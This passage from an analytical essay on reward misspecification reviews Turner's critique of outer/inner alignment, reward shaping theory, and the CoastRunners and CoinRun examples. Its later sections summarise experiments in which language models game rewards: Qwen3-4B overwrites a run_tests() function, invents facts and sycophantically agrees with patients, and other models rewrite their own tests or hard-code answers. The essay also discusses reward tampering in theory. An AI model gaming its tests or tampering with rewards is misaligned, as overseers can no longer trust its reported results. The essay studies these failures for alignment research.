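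Another difficulty is that human values would count as human-compatible whatever produced them. If people had become perfectly faithful to their reward circuits, their values would still be called human values, and the same reasoning would support making agents faithful to their reward. A designer who wants an agent to value gold coins, however, has chosen the target in advance. The human case gives her reason to expect the agent's values to differ from what the reward picks out, but not to expect them to differ in the direction she needs.

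Turner guesses that the evidence amounts to only about one bit against the outer/inner approach, which roughly halves the odds that the approach is the right one. Someone who had thought it 50% likely to be right would drop to about 33%, and someone who had started at 80% would still be at about 67%.

### Tampering with the score

The tampering argument is the closest of the four to a proof. Turner takes literal outer alignment to mean specifying a real-world procedure, P, that produces high numbers only if good things are happening. P must run on something physical, such as a computer or a person with a button. Even if P reliably produces huge numbers when the AI does what people want, the AI could get higher numbers by changing the output directly. So with enough options and time, a search for the highest output will end in tampering, or in something else people don't want that scores even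 higher.

One could try having P penalise tampering. Turner replies that the penalties would stop once the tampering was complete, while the gains would continue. Suppose honest work earns 1 per step, while tampering takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 1,000, and then earns 10 per step. Honest work earns more over 1,000 steps (1,000 against −100), but tampering earns much more over 10,000 steps (89,900 against 10,000).

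Judging by these numbers, the argument requires a long horizon and an output that can still go up. In the maze, the output has less room to rise. If the watcher can press the button only once per maze, an agent that always reaches the coin already has the highest possible score. A real agent might fail in 2 mazes out of 100, and tampering would raise its score only if the tampering failed less often than that. But the limit is part of the equipment, so an agent that could rewire the counter could get around it.

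The argument also applies only to physical scores. Turner distinguishes the physical computation of a loss from the mathematical function it implements. A function that assigns 1 to touching the gold coin stays the same when somebody rewires the button, so an agent could in principle maximise the function without touching the wires, although its updates come from the physical button.

If Turner is right, every physical reward is misspecified as a target once the agent is capable enough, so the label "misspecified" couldn't help anyone choose between two rewards. In another dialogue in the essay, a defender of outer alignment answers that some objectives are harder to game than others. Turner replies that such differences don't matter in the limit of strong optimisation, which is where the outer/inner approach is supposed to work.

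### Good enough for a particular agent

Christiano's version of the approach doesn't need that limit. In a comment on a draft of the essay, he clarified that a reward can differ from how good an action is, as long as the two correlate on the states the agent can reach and the agent can't predict where they will differ.

It matters a good deal whether the agent can predict the watcher's mistakes. Suppose the watcher mistakes silver for gold 5% of the time. If these mistakes are random, going for silver earns an average of 0.05 presses, and even an agent that wants only presses should go for gold. Now suppose the watcher always makes the mistake when a lamp shines on the glass, which happens in 5% of the mazes, and never otherwise. The watcher is just as accurate overall, but an agent that has noticed the lamp's effect can take the silver in exactly those mazes and get a press every time.

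On this view, a reward is good or bad only relative to an agent. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* defined outer alignment as requiring sufficiently good outcomes if the *actual* AI maximised the reward to the best of its abilities, so the reward doesn't have to withstand arbitrary optimisation. This answers the tampering argument for any agent that can't get at the button, and it lets designers compare rewards again. But they must know what their agent will be able to do. A reward that was good enough in March might not be in June, after the agent has learned about the lamp, even though the watcher hasn't changed.

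In the interview, Christiano had also distinguished between high and low stakes. When stakes are low, meaning that no single decision can do much harm, designers can keep retraining the system while it acts. It may behave badly for a while in new situations, but those situations become training data, and with a good enough reward function the system should recover. Taking a silver coin is a low-stakes mistake, but replacing the window is not, because afterwards the watcher can no longer correct the agent.

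Christiano preferred this division because low stakes are a feature of the environment, not of the algorithm. He said that assuming an agent will internalise whatever objective the designers use is "kind of like helping yourself to some sort of magical ingredient". The same complaint could be made about Turner's maze, where the agent cares about gold coins because Turner stipulates that it does. Still, Christiano and Turner have similar views on the terminology. Christiano didn't expect a finished solution to have an outer part and an inner part, and he used outer alignment mainly as a warm-up problem.

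Turner reports that Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, treats the older description, "training optimises the network to get lots of reward", as an approximation, like Newtonian mechanics. The counterpart to quantum mechanics is the description of reward as supplying a sequence of gradients on the data that actually occurred, which is more faithful but harder to reason with. Shah would tell people who use the older description that it is leaky and that they should be sharply aware of this.

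The comparison slightly overstates how good the approximation is, because physicists know roughly where Newtonian mechanics stops working, and nobody has worked out comparable limits for reward. If the mazes contain no silver coins, "training optimises the network to get presses" fits the gold-seeker and the disc-seeker equally well, so the designers can't use it to predict which one they will get.

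### Hubinger's later definitions

Hubinger has changed his definitions several times since *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he called an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if it would do nothing people would judge bad when pursuing its apparent objective without mistakes. He acknowledged in a footnote that the definition of outer alignment gets "a bit tricky" for reinforcement learning, where he required the optimal policy in the environment that the model actually experiences.

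Turner finds this unclear, because a reinforcement learner's choices affect what data it gets. For example, someone who likes candy and refuses to see a dentist will collect no data at the dentist's. The word "all" also makes the test demanding. If the agent only experiences mazes without silver coins, the disc-seeker's behaviour is optimal too, so even a watcher who never makes a mistake would fail to provide an outer-aligned reward.

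Hubinger later proposed describing any plan for building a safe model as a *training story*. Its *training goal* is a mechanistic description of the model the designers hope to get. Its *training rationale* is their reason for expecting that model and not another. For the maze, the training goal might describe a network that locates the gold coin and plans a route to it, whatever other discs lie on the way. The rationale might be that the mazes vary too much for the agent to memorise a route, and that many contain silver coins, which the watcher can tell from gold.

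The outer/inner plan becomes one such story, whose training goal is a model that optimises its reward function. Putting it this way revealed what he called "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology", which was to presume that the right way to build an aligned model was to find an aligned loss function and then train a model to optimise it. Without that presumption, a training story can still show why the watcher's errors are faults. Pressing the button for silver undermines the rationale, whether or not the button is supposed to describe a goal.

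The maze relies on another definition, which Hubinger gave Turner privately. Under this definition, the designers hope for a model with the goal that the reward function describes, so if they reward getting gold coins, they hope for an agent that cares about gold coins. The possibility of a fake display doesn't count against the reward. Turner found this definition "pretty lax" and disagreed with it less than with the demand for an objective that is safe to optimise. The definition assumes that people can tell which goal a reward function describes. The designers may say that they press the button for gold coins, but the presses alone would fit metal discs just as well.

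In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways, and outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. Such oversight is hard because the overseer has no access to ground truth. People can correct the problems they find in a transcript if they can read and judge it, but a smarter system may do things too complex for them to follow. This brings outer alignment close to the feedback sense of misspecification. In the maze, the worry would be that the watcher no longer understands what is happening behind the glass, which would arise even if the agent had no interest in the button.

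The target sense is still in use, however. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), introduces reward misspecification through King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn into gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. In this version, a genie optimises exactly what the king specified. Turner's objection is that training doesn't produce agents that optimise exactly what was specified.

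### What Turner concedes

Turner agrees that, other things equal, it is better to reward an agent for good acts, such as making someone smile, and penalise it for bad ones, such as hurting people. He rejects the much stronger demand for a reward signal that can't reasonably be gamed and that remains correct far outside normal human experience. He thinks people retreat to the weaker claim when someone challenges the stronger one. He also accepts that in chess one can simply reward winning, without worrying about what kind of thinking a reward for capturing the queen would encourage, because chess is fully observable and a program can check who has won.

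He favours rewarding good acts, such as making someone smile, because he thinks the reward will probably strengthen some of the values that led to them, not because it expresses a goal. He gives only a little weight to the fact that reinforcement learning researchers usually reward what they want. The idea of optimising reward goes back to the control theory of the 1950s, so they may have inherited the practice without checking whether it is the best way to shape a network.

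Turner imagines an AI that already cares about people. Its trainers put it in artificial situations designed to make it misbehave. In one, it believes that someone outside the lab will die before it can get permission to leave, so it leaves without permission, and the trainers penalise it. The penalty is correct as feedback on the act, because they did not want it to leave. But the update also makes the AI less likely to help someone who is dying, so the penalty is less useful for producing an AI that cares about people. Turner describes this as a mostly theoretical concern, and he has no experiment to support it.

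Given this concession, the feedback sense of misspecification applies by default. If the watcher presses the button for a silver coin, Turner has as much reason as Christiano or Hubinger to call the press a mistake. Designers who find such presses in the training record should correct them unless they have evidence about their particular learner that justifies leaving them in.

The concession doesn't bring back the target sense, but Christiano's condition partly does, for an agent that can reach the window and predict what the watcher will believe. Turner would add that being able to fake a video doesn't make an agent want to. It would also have to care about the button presses, or have come across the trick in training and been rewarded for it. The designers can check their records for a rewarded trick, but they can't learn what the agent cares about by examining the watcher and the button.

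## Rewarding a dog for lifting its paws: rewards that are not meant to state the goal

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner gives an example of a reward that misdescribes the trainer's goal. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, the trainer first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. She doesn't particularly want a dog with lifted paws, but the treat makes the dog more likely to lift them again, and a dog that often lifts its paws is closer to standing.

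Giving a dog treats for lifting its paws works even though lifted paws are not what the trainer ultimately wants. But if the trainer keeps rewarding them, the dog could end up lifting its paws, eating, dropping back down and starting again. Turner quotes David Udell, who helped him brainstorm for the essay, making a similar point about children. A childhood can briefly encourage behaviour that nobody would want an adult to optimise.

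Engineers who train agents do the same thing and call it reward shaping. They add a *shaping reward* to speed or guide learning, without meaning it to state what they ultimately want, so resemblance to the goal is the wrong test for it. Reinforcement-learning theorists instead check whether the added reward changes which policies are best, or how well a particular learner does with it by some separate measure.

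### Bonuses that cancel out

A bonus for progress can easily go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle to a goal by rewarding it for moving closer. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, because it earned reward on each approach and lost none when it moved away, so it never had to arrive. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) warn of the same problem with a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, since the bonuses for touching it can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

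In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of bonus that avoids this. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the formula. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

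F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

In state A the dog has all its paws on the ground, and in state B its front paws are up. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, lifting the paws earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and lowering them earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second bonus comes one step later, so its discounted value at the start is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the total for lifting and then lowering the paws is zero.

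The same cancellation happens along any path. The potential of each state after the first is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. In an endless run, only −Φ(start) is left over. This shifts the return of every policy from that starting point by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Now suppose that from B the dog can also stand up, which earns 1 and ends the episode, in a final state with potential 0. The discounted returns, starting from A, are:

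| Bonus | Lift paws, then stand | Rock between A and B forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.9 for each lift, no charge for lowering | 1.80 | 4.74 |
| Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | −0.10 | −1.00 |

The plain bonus makes rocking better than standing still. With the backwards potential in the last row, standing still beats rocking by 0.90, the same margin as with no bonus. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property, so its potential can be wrong and can change during training without altering which policies are best.

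According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the theorem requires that the task go on forever or end in an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves. If episodes have a finite length, the final states must have a potential of zero. Suppose the dog could also end the episode by going to sleep, which earns nothing, and the designer mistakenly gave sleep a potential of 5. Going to sleep from B would then earn 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, while standing would earn 1 − 1 = 0. No later step could take the 5 back, because the episode would be over.

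A designer can instead shrink the bonuses over the course of training until none are left, much as a dog trainer stops rewarding lifted paws. Researchers proposed this after showing that another group's earlier method for converting any bonus into potential-based form could change the optimal policy.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on everything the agent has seen so far. They are concerned with rewards for curiosity, which can leave an agent stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random, because it can never predict the next picture. A potential that counts the different places the agent has visited avoids this problem, because the count stops rising once the agent has visited them all. From then on, the bonus is the same whatever the agent does. They prove that potentials like this one, which are bounded and never fall, preserve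 the best policy once learning has converged.

### A different first guess

Wiewiora showed why such bonuses are harmless in *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. He compared a learner that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values for state s. Given the same experiences, the two learners change their Q-values by the same amounts at every step. They also behave identically under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions.

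For these learners, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting from a different first guess. This fits the shaping view well, because the bonus is labelled as reward and seems to mark some states as good, yet it only does what a change to the learner's starting point could do.

Wiewiora points out that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions to find the goal for the first time. With optimistic estimates and a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding one constant to the whole potential can make the bonuses more effective, even though it doesn't change the differences in potential between states. The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus won't change which behavior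 is best, but it doesn't guarantee that the bonus will help the agent learn.

### When the objective makes a poor reward

The second test drops the requirement that the reward preserve the best policies. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced it, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. They begin with a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments in which the agent might live. The optimal reward for a given learner is

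r* = the reward function r that maximises E[fitness of the life that the learner leads when it learns from r]

where the average runs over the environments. The designer's objective is now one thing and the agent's reward another. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* draws the same line: the problem fixes the objective, and the designer chooses the reward.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent planned with a learned model that used the current observation as the full state of the environment, so it took no account of where the last worm had been.

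With the obvious reward, 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, the agent ate an average of 1.09 worms in its lifetime, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The agent's model kept predicting food in places where the agent had found it before, and the agent usually got stuck. The best reward found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the agent had not recently done in that spot. With it, the agent explored the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms.

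In another experiment, the agent had to learn to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gave a slightly higher reward for a half-open box than for a closed one, even when the agent was hungry. The agent practised on the empty boxes, so it had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Some other rewards produced even more box-opening, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

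A potential-based bonus could not have helped the worm-eater. Singh and colleagues explain that such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this agent needed a lasting change in behaviour because its faulty model made staying stuck seem optimal. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that a creature that fully understood the world would be best designed to want only to maximise its descendants. Creatures without that understanding do better if they also want food and sex.

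This agent aimed at its reward. It planned by value iteration, which Turner accepts as optimising reward in the full sense, and the best reward to give it still differed from the designers' objective. The case for treating reward as a tool therefore requires only that the learner be limited, whether or not Turner is right about what policies pursue.

The test needs a fitness function, though. Counting worms is easy, but the designers of a household robot would have to write down a measure of good service before they could use it to compare rewards. If the measure had a flaw, a search through 54,000 reward functions would tend to find the ones whose agents exploited it. The designers would still face the problem of stating an objective, but in the measure they use to choose the reward instead of in the reward itself.

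### Paying for means as if they were ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show how badly a mistaken bonus can turn out if an agent does maximise it. In their introduction, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but the assistant thinks she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

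Their formal example has three states, which can stand for a dog lying down, lifting its paws and standing. The trainer's true rewards are 0 for lying down, −1 for lifted paws (a half-raised dog is a nuisance) and a large number M for standing. When the dog tries to get up from lying down, it succeeds with a small probability ε. From lifted paws it can stay as it is or go on to stand, and after standing it lies down again. A dog that always goes on earns, on average per step,

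ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this is about 1.12. A dog that keeps its paws in the air forever earns an average of −1, the lowest possible.

Suppose the trainer gives a reward of b for lifted paws when she should give a penalty of 1. A dog that holds the pose receives b every step. A dog that goes on to stand averages (b + 20)/17 per step, because it then spends most of its time lying down. Holding the pose yields more reward once b exceeds 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for standing.

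Marklund and colleagues use *value* for the future reward that a state leads to, measured against the long-run average. Lifted paws have a high value, about 16.8 more than lying down, because standing is one step away. They say that a reward function *conflates* reward and value if, apart from shifting and scaling, it is a mixture

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

with β above 0. By the formulas in Marklund and colleagues' appendix, a β of about 0.13 is enough to make the dog hold its pose at these settings. Their main theorem covers mixtures as slight as one likes: for any minimum β, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the mixed reward earns the true average of −1.

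Value would also have been a natural choice of potential. The dog would then have received 16.8 for lifting its paws, 2.1 for going on to stand and −18.9 for lying down again, which sums to zero, and nothing for holding the pose. Rewarding changes in value is safe, but the trouble comes from giving the value itself as a reward repeatedly for as long as the dog stays put.

They are mainly worried about rewards that a system learns from people. In a common method, people see two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. The method assumes that they pick the clip with more reward. But people may also care about the state a clip ends in. If they do, and the clips are single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. For the dog, with ε = 1/15, M then has to exceed only about 1.08 for the maximising policy to be the worst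 one.

The theorem about slight mixtures covers only this three-state example, and it concerns policies that maximise the mixed reward, however they arise. A slighter mixture also requires a larger M. The proof assumes M above 9/β² and ε below β/3, so a β of 0.1 requires M above 900, though these bounds are sufficient rather than necessary. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other settings where good states are hard to revisit and some merely promising state is easy to stay in, but they leave the general theorem to future work. They also acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures.

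They also describe two Atari games from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key it needed to complete the level. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching the suspect.

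### Reward as evidence

A person who prefers the clip that ends near the key gives good information about value, but the learning method treats it as information about reward. On this description, the error is in that inference, and the person may have made no mistake in choosing between the clips.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes a similar approach to rewards in animals and people. The paper tries to explain how we can learn from simple signals such as the taste of sugar and yet come to care about our children or a mathematical proof. De Font-Reaulx argues that the signal is evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this to sight, where a signal from the retina updates our sense of how far away a thing is, but we perceive the distance and not the signal. Other kinds of evidence can also change the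 estimate of basic value, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less.

A reward can then be inaccurate, like a faulty thermometer, without being anyone's goal. According to De Font-Reaulx, ordinary reward learning still arrives at the right values if the signal equals basic value on average for each kind of step. If standing is worth 1 and the treats give a signal of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the errors average out. But if healthy eating is what matters and the signal tracks sugar, more experience makes the learner more confident in the wrong values.

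Shaping complicates this, because misleading evidence can still lead to the right decisions. Treats for lifted paws are misleading because lifted paws have no value of their own, and potential-based bonuses also fail de Font-Reaulx's condition. A learner that receives these bonuses ends up with an estimate that is off by Φ(s) in every state. But the error is the same for every action available in that state, so the learner still picks the right one.

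De Font-Reaulx adds that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not press its own reward button, because doing so would create false evidence. This holds for an agent that has some idea of what its rewards are evidence of, but a neural network's update rule does not represent this. The rule multiplies by whatever reward it is given, so a network would discount a suspect reward only if it had learned to in training or been designed to.

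### Which faults the theory recognises

A reward function can reward things the designers don't want and still be a sound target. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires only that the policies that maximise the reward are also best by the designers' objective. A reward for lifting paws meets this requirement if there is a matching penalty for lowering them. The bicycle's reward does not meet it, and neither does a treat worth more than 1.25 for holding the pose.

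Singh and colleagues' optimal reward defines the tool sense relative to a learner, a range of environments and a lifetime. The worm-eater's reward worked very well for an agent with a bad model. An agent that remembered where the last worm had been would gain little from such a strong reward for novelty, and might do better with the plain reward for eating.

Feedback is harder to judge one reward at a time. Whether a treat for lifted paws is the mistake it appears to be in isolation depends on the penalty the dog later receives for lowering them, or on whether the trainer phases out the treats. The reward for a silver coin in Turner's maze had no such later penalty or phase-out, so it still counts as an error.

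All of this concerns which policies are best, but training may settle on a different policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists as unresolved how the speed at which a bonus changes affects the learner's stability. Even a fixed bonus can affect where training ends up. In Chung and colleagues' example, an agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 0. Adding 1 to both is potential-based shaping, with a potential of −1 for the starting state and 0 for the end, so by the theorem the better action stays better. Yet some of their runs with rewards of 2 and 1 settled on the worse action.

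## The boat that circles and the agent that ignores the coin

Researchers often use two video games to illustrate specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In CoastRunners, the score rewarded the unwanted behaviour during training. In CoinRun, the agent learned unwanted behaviour even though training never rewarded it.

### A boat that scores without finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed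 into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

OpenAI blames a misspecified reward function and describes the agent as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals" over other measures of success. The diagnosis doesn't depend on reward being the boat's goal, though that description makes it sound like one. Suppose an episode lasts 60 seconds, finishing the race gives a one-time reward of 10, and the lagoon has three targets that give 1 each and return every 5 seconds. A boat that circles for the whole minute hits all three targets 12 times and gets a total reward of 36.

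Suppose also that early in training the boat finishes in 99 episodes out of 100 and circles in one. Its average return is 10.26. A policy-gradient algorithm that compares each episode with this average multiplies the update by 25.74 after the circling episode and by −0.26 after each finishing episode. Circling becomes much more probable and finishing less probable. If the reward for finishing had been 40, the average would have been 39.96 and the multiplier for circling would have been −3.96.

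This explanation doesn't refer to what the boat wants. The boat circled, circling earned reward, and the updates made circling more common. A boat with no goals could have ended up in the lagoon the same way. The explanation still identifies a specific fault, that circling earned 36 points and finishing earned 10, so the designers know what to change.

The score is therefore misspecified in every sense. A maximiser would circle, circling outscored finishing during training, and the trained boat circles. As with the trash robot's button, the points in the lagoon mattered only because the boat reached them during training.

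Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. A potential-based version would have to subtract a point whenever a target reappeared, so a minute of circling would earn at most 3 points.

### The same training with and without a loophole

OpenAI does not describe a second boat trained on a corrected score, so its example has no control. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide one for Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the model on 992 programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

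In the version with a loophole, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model's code defined a function with that name, the new function replaced the real one, so the model could pass by writing a test that checked nothing. Nobody had told the model to do this or trained it on examples.

Wong and colleagues ran the training ten times, with the exercises in a different order each time. In all ten runs, answers that passed only the model's own tests eventually outnumbered correct ones. When they closed the loophole, the same training made the model a much better programmer.

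The outcome also depended on how hard the exercises were. The model initially solved about 20% of them, so an honest attempt that compiled earned 1.1 on average, while a successful overwrite earned 3.5. On an easier set, where the model initially solved 49%, an honest attempt earned about 2.0, and only six runs in ten began hacking, about 70 steps later than on the harder set. Doubling the training length on the easier set made little difference, so the easier exercises did not merely delay hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which used the same model, also found that results varied between runs.

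A second experiment involved no trick with the tests. Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies and earned separate scores for detail (the number of factual claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia) and quality. Wong and colleagues trained ten models with equal weights and ten with the weight on detail doubled, using the same prompts:

| Average score | Before training | Equal weights | Detail doubled |
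|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

When the weight on detail was doubled, the models learned to invent dates, places and awards. If a biography makes six claims and the checker can confirm three of them, adding an invented seventh raises the detail score by 0.067 and lowers the correctness score by 0.071. This is a small net loss when the two scores have equal weight, but a gain of 0.062 when detail counts double.

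Neither weighting is obviously misspecified as a target, because an agent that knew enough history would score best under either by making 15 true claims. Qwen3-4B apparently did not know enough, and for a model with its knowledge, even the equal weights score invention higher. Under the equal weights, the inventing models score 1.46, while the models trained on those weights score at most 1.40. Yet over 200 steps of training, the equal weights kept the models away from invention. A designer who judged the two reward functions only by which finished model each scored higher would have missed the difference between them.

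A medical chat experiment shows the difference between the target sense and the feedback sense more clearly. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion. An agent that always knew the right answer would give it to get the higher reward. But a model that is often wrong earns more if its wrong answers match the patient's suggestions, and Qwen3-4B learned to agree with patients. The reward was therefore sound as a target for a well-informed agent but misspecified as feedback for Qwen3-4B.

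### A loophole that most models left alone

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure test passing and correctness separately. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them, using each once, to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test. The training reward is 1 if the test passes, plus a small reward for correct formatting. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the answer solves the original problem. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

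Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning began straight away. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although tampering with the files would have earned the same reward. The test was equally misspecified as a target for all eight, but it gave harmful feedback only to models that tampered often enough for the updates to reinforce the tampering.

A small amount of prior training could change that. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the whole set, and its cheating rate was still near zero afterward. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it began to cheat within 100 steps and ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before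 fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of problems correctly.

Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning. Some smaller models needed more examples before they cheated. With 2,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time when 5% of them were contaminated, and around 50% of the time at higher proportions. The fine-tuning also led to kinds of cheating beyond the original trick. Of the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 38% cheated, up from 3%, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers.

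The reinforcement-learning reward was identical with and without the contaminated examples, so it can't by itself explain why one Qwen2.5-7B cheated and the other did not. That supports Turner's advice to ask what the whole training process instils. But the reward is still part of the explanation. The researchers had used the same faulty test to choose the fine-tuning examples, and cheating solutions passed it. Correcting the reward also reduced cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward for each detected cheat, the model cheated less than 20% of the time, instead of the 96% it had been heading towards, and its arithmetic kept improving. Telling it in the prompt not to tamper suppressed cheating too, but the stricter wording reduced the share of correct answers to zero.

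### A coin at the end of every level

The agent in CoinRun was never rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this platform game, in which a program generates each level, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the agent could reach, and the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

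Such an agent still picks up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how many by training a similar agent on 100,000 levels and comparing it with a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and the program in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

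It is hard to say exactly what the agent had learned to pursue. The training algorithm also uses a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right all 114 times. If it had been seeking the positions the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

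### Two reward functions, one agent

On the training levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are the same amount, given at the same moment. Suppose Ana writes a reward function that gives 10 for touching the coin, and Ben writes one that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end, wherever the coin is. They each train an agent, starting from the same initial weights and using the same random numbers.

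Both agents play the first level identically because they have the same weights. They receive the same rewards, so the algorithm makes the same update and they start the second level with the same weights again. The same reasoning applies to every later level, so Ana and Ben end up with identical agents. It also applies to the critic, which learns only from the numbers too. The two functions only need to agree in the episodes that occur, provided that the learner never has access to the code.

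The usual verdict on the agent nevertheless depends on what the programmer wrote and wanted:

| The programmer wants | The code rewards | Verdict on the test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Touching the coin | Correct reward, wrong goal |
| Coins | Reaching the end | Misspecified reward |
| The end | Reaching the end | Success |
| The end | Touching the coin | Success despite a misspecified reward |

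All four rows describe the same weights and behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization by whether the unwanted behaviour scores well or poorly on the reward function. Making this distinction in the test levels means scoring behaviour with a reward function that no longer affects the agent. Running past the coin scores poorly on Ana's function and well on Ben's.

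In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems, so the label depends on what was intended. We can't tell from the training which it was meant to do, because the line was always yellow.

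So "correct reward, wrong goal" is partly a claim about the training and partly a claim about the programmer. The claim about the training is that no episode rewarded behaviour the designers did not want. If the designers want coins, this is equally true of Ana's function and Ben's, so the two are equally correct in the feedback sense. It is not true of CoastRunners, where some recorded episodes rewarded circling. The claim about the programmer is that Ana's reward was correct and Ben's was not. This concerns levels that neither agent had played, and it explains nothing about the agent they got.

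### What the written function would have done next

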